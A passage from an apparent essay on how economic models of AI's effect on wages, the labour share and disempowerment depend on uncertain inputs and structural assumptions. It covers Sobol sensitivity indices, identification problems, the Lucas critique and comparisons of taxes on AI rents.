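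The results also depend on how quickly wages in cognitive occupations adjust. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay is 42.2% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If wages take about seven years to close half the gap to the market-clearing level, their pay is 2.8% higher than without AI and 24% are unemployed. Total unemployment ranges from 3.1% to 15.2%, depending on how quickly wages adjust. So even if AI did as much work as the extreme scenario assumes, unemployment might never rise enough to make that scenario unmistakable.

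Changing one input at a time can miss what happens when several change together. In their model, the average wage rises only if, approximately,

ε > [ψ((1 − ρ)/a − 0.5) − 0.1] / 0.6

Here ε is the percentage of extra capital from the top row of the table, ψ is the part of AI's work that it does alone, ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated task, and a is the productivity gain in logarithms. For wages to rise, ε has to exceed about 1.3 with the substantial scenario's settings, or about 2.4 if AI does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks.

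Korinek and colleagues report one such combination, with an ε of 1 and new jobs as hard to find as in the extreme scenario. GDP rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by about 7%. Keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take 84% of the extra GDP, compared with little more than a third in the extreme scenario. A smaller technological change could therefore make it much harder to compensate the people who lose income.

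Lennox and Dixon ran nine alternatives to their main simulation of Australia, and the gain in GDP ranged from 18.3% to 45.9%. The most important input was the thickness of the tail in the distribution of productivity gains, meaning how many tasks gain far more than the average. A published score might show that AI can assist with 64% of an occupation's tasks, but not how much it helps with each one. With thin tails, their formula implies that AI would at least double a worker's output on about 0.8% of the tasks, before counting the cost of AI services, compared with about 12% with fat tails. Moving from thin to fat tails more than doubled the GDP gain, and Lennox and Dixon acknowledge there is little evidence on which is right.

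The amount of full automation also depends on the assumed overlap between tasks that suit AI assistance and tasks that suit full automation. AI fully automated 4.9% of labour's tasks when the overlap was strong and 12.5% when it was weak. That difference matters more for disempowerment than the size of GDP does.

Ordinary elasticities mattered much less. Raising them from 0.25 to 0.75 changed the GDP gain by only 2.6 percentage points. But tasks are complements throughout that range, and the test doesn't cover elasticities above one, where labour can lose nearly all its income to cheap machines.

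### Dividing up the uncertainty

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes testing one input at a time as a perfunctory check of robustness, although most published analyses still do it. A more thorough method varies all the uncertain inputs together and calculates the share of the variance in the outcome that comes from each, called its Sobol index.

As a simplified example, suppose AI takes over tasks worth either 10% or 30% of national income, and creates either no new tasks for humans or one for every two it automates. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally likely. If we ignore any savings from automation, the labour share falls by the following number of percentage points.

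| | No new tasks | One new task for every two automated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take tasks worth 10% of income | 10 | 5 |
| Machines take tasks worth 30% of income | 30 | 15 |

The average fall is 15 points and the variance is 87.5. For an outcome Y and an input X, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index measures how much the average outcome varies with one input, as a share of the outcome's total variance. The average fall is 7.5 points with little automation and 22.5 with a lot. These averages have a variance of 56.25, which gives automation an index of 0.64. The index for new tasks is 0.29. The remaining 0.07 comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because new tasks matter more when there is more automation to offset. The total index, which *SSRCA* (2025) uses for agent-based models, adds an input's interactions to its first-order index.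 It is 0.71 for automation and 0.36 for new tasks, and these add up to more than one because both include the interaction.

An index also depends on the range of values the modeller chooses to test. If the modeller felt sure that automated tasks were worth between 28% and 30% of income, and tested only those two values, the index for automation would drop to about 0.01. Automation would matter as much as before, but its index would be low because the modeller was confident about its value.

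Calculating Sobol indices takes many simulations. According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), the calculation takes N × (d + 2) runs for a model with d inputs, where N is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Eight inputs and an N of 1,000 would take 10,000 runs. Researchers therefore often test only some of the inputs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes a COVID-19 model with 14 parameters, where testing two to four of them took more than 10,000 runs.

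In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig tested eight inputs with an N of only 64, which took about 1,150 runs because his version of the method uses more runs per sample. For wealth inequality, the spread in households' returns had a total index of about 0.61, and the persistence of those returns had one of about 0.24. Tax avoidance and moving wealth abroad each had an index of about 0.05, but a second analysis of the same size gave values closer to 0.13. Unequal returns therefore fairly clearly matter within the model, but the smaller indices are rough. For the government's net worth, the elasticity of substitution had an index of about 1.0, and nothing else mattered much. Lennox and Dixon found that elasticities mattered little for GDP, so an input that matters in one model may not matter for a different outcome in another.

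Those indices come from the version of the model without an AI rent. In the second version, Wossnig tested a rent that grows as automation spreads, instead of staying at about 13% of output. If the foreign AI company can charge a higher markup as AI becomes more essential, the rent rises to about a quarter of output. If AI also takes over a growing share of production, the rent approaches half of output and the company ends up with at least 95% of the country's capital. Wossnig calls the constant rent a conservative floor, but that holds only if AI companies keep their market power, because the rent falls to zero in his own test of competition.

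### Different models that fit the same data

Different settings can produce the same history, so more data doesn't always show which settings are right. Suppose that in one model AI automates 10% of labour's tasks and creates one new task for labour for every two it automates, while in another it automates 5% and creates none. If automation barely reduces costs, the labour share falls from 60% to 57% in both models, and we can't use national accounts to determine which is right.

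The difference matters if automation triples and AI can also do the new tasks, because the labour share then falls to 42% in the first model and 51% in the second. To find out which model is right, researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a count of people doing jobs that didn't exist before.

Economists call this an identification problem, and it is common in large models. In *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, Naumann-Woleske and Knicker (2021) studied an ABM and several standard macroeconomic models. In each model, changing a few "stiff" combinations of parameters strongly affected the results, while changing other, "sloppy" combinations made almost no difference. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) reports that two or three combinations are usually important.

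This makes large models easier to explore. By following the stiff combinations, Naumann-Woleske and Knicker recovered every pattern of unemployment that a medium-sized ABM could produce. In that ABM, these combinations pointed towards nearby sudden changes in the economy's behaviour, so the method might help locate a tipping point into disempowerment. But a combination that has no effect on the data so far may matter a great deal later. In the example above, raising automation and new tasks together leaves the labour share unchanged until AI learns to do the new tasks.

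### Choices that these tests leave alone

All these tests vary numbers within one set of equations. If the equations include no AI buyers, or no way for a government to stop paying benefits, the modeller can't learn what difference either would make, however many times they run the model.

A modeller can partly solve this by writing several versions of a model and treating the choice of version as another input, though this covers only the versions someone has thought of. Some inputs, such as the size of an AI rent, also exist only in some versions. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) describes a similar problem in farming, where some decisions are optional and others depend on them. The usual variance-based methods are inadequate for such models because they assume that every input can vary independently.

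The long-run supply of capital is one of the most important structural choices. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, wages and the rent of capital share the gain in productivity approximately according to

0.6 × wage growth + 0.4 × growth in rent = productivity growth

In the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by about 3.2%. Wages have to rise by about 5.4% if the rent on capital can't change, but by only about 2% if the rent rises by 4.6%, as it does in the main version. The result that workers gain therefore comes largely from assuming a fixed return on capital. That assumption may be reasonable over several decades, but it is less so if AI needs land or energy whose supply can't grow.

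Assumptions about new human tasks affect the results just as much. Suppose AI in the extreme scenario created one new task for every two it automated, as in the modest scenario. By Korinek and colleagues' formula, the labour share would be about 57% instead of 49% if the return on capital stayed the same, so most of the fall would disappear. But people would need new tasks equal to 13.5% of their existing ones by 2030, probably a much faster pace than in the decades that the one-for-two ratio comes from. A model may therefore overstate the danger if it assumes no new tasks, or understate it if it assumes the historical ratio.

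Models with fixed preferences leave out the cultural side of disempowerment, in which AI changes what people want. Lennox and Dixon give their single household the same tastes before and after AI and treat its higher consumption as a gain in welfare. The extra purchases would still count as a gain if AI systems had persuaded people to want whatever AI companies sell. Fixed preferences can also make the prospects for human work look worse than they are, because people might come to value live music or human care more as they get richer.

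Assuming that institutions stay fixed can also mislead in either direction. People look safer than they are if the model's government always pays benefits, and more vulnerable than they are if its voters never demand a new tax.

A short horizon leaves out slow effects. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the extra research that AI makes possible would eventually raise the stock of useful ideas by about 10%, but only 0.6% by 2030. Stopping early can also make a temporary effect look permanent. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes a simulated economy in which the effect of people's initial effort eventually fades to zero. A modeller who suspects hysteresis should run the simulation for longer to check whether the effects of a temporary loss of influence also fade.

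The choices in the upper half of this table tend to hide the danger, and those in the lower half tend to exaggerate it.

| Assumption | Conclusion it favours | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount of capital is available at an unchanged return | Average wages rise | Whether returns stay high after years of heavy investment in AI |
| New human tasks keep pace with automation as in the past | The labour share recovers | How many people do new kinds of work, and how soon AI can do it |
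| AI doesn't change what people want | Higher spending means better lives | Trials comparing the later choices of people with and without AI advice |
| Governments keep paying benefits | People are secure without work | Whether benefits fall where workers pay a shrinking share of taxes |
| The simulation ends within a few years | Losses stay small | Whether results are still changing at the end of a longer run |
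| AI creates no new human tasks | The labour share keeps falling | Whether new work appears in the occupations that use AI most |
| Automation follows a fixed schedule | Nothing can slow it | Whether firms automate less when wages fall or AI costs more |
| People never rebuild lost skills | Dependence on AI is permanent | How quickly organisations recover skills after they stop outsourcing |
| Foreign AI companies can't take their income home | They buy most of the country's capital | How much of their foreign income AI companies reinvest |
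| Voters and unions never respond | Decline meets no opposition | Strikes, election results and new laws in the places most exposed to AI |

### When a policy changes people's behaviour

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised using past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy. People adapt to policies, so a rule that described their behaviour well may stop doing so when the policy changes.

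In Bordot and Lorentz's model, people who lose their income reduce their spending gradually. A modeller could fit such a rule perfectly to past recessions, but most of the people in the data would have expected to find work again. Someone who believed that AI had ended her occupation for good might cut her spending immediately. If the government had promised her a permanent basic income, she might hardly cut it at all. A simulation that kept the old rule would then get the effect of the basic income wrong.

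Wossnig concedes that his model is open to this criticism, and expects the foreign owner of the AI to respond most strongly to a tax. One extension of the model lets the company book more of its income in a low-tax country. As this became easier, the host country's revenue fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output, and foreign ownership of its capital rose from 34% to 48%. He left out other responses, such as companies acting before an announced tax takes effect.

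Many economists respond to Lucas's critique by giving the people in their models goals instead of fixed rules. The households in Maresca's model, for example, save more because they expect AI to arrive. This works only if the goals stay the same and the modeller knows what people expect. The deeper problem, according to Wossnig, is that AI may change what a firm is and what workers do, while modellers have to take their numbers from the economy before those changes.

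### Is it enough to compare policies?

Modellers often reply that they don't need an accurate forecast to compare policies. Wossnig describes models like his as better suited to conditional questions, such as which tax reaches a foreign company's AI rent, than to predicting who will own the capital in a given year. This is reasonable when the model's errors affect the results for each policy about equally. If a model overstates output by 20% under both a wealth tax and an income tax, it can still rank the two correctly.

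His ranking of taxes on AI passed one such test. He varied the AI rent from 10% to 40% of the value that AI and cognitive workers produce together. Foreign ownership and tax revenue changed a lot, but at every rent level the levy on AI revenue fell on the rent and the robot tax missed most of it. That result follows largely from what each tax applies to, so it should hold in other models with such a rent.

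The effect of taxing foreign owners is less dependable because it changes with the model's structure. In the first version, which has no AI rent, foreign ownership almost disappears even without a tax, and a 50% tax on foreign owners' profits only speeds this up by nearly 60 periods. In the second version, a tax on the rent lowers foreign ownership in the long run. A government deciding whether it needs such a tax would have to know which version is closer to its own economy.

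Policy comparisons also fail when the model omits something that affects one policy more than another. Wossnig notes that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies, and that Canada and India have dropped their digital taxes. His model leaves out retaliation, which would make a levy on American AI companies more costly but probably wouldn't affect a tax on residents' wealth.

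Political influence can cause the same problem. Suppose a model shows that people would receive 12 a year from a state-funded basic income, or 10 from shares they own. If both are certain to continue, the basic income is better. But if the government has a 70% chance of continuing the payments and a 95% chance of respecting people's ownership of the shares, the expected amounts are 8.4 and 9.5, and the ranking reverses. An economic model that leaves out politics can't supply these probabilities, which may also depend on the policy the government chooses.
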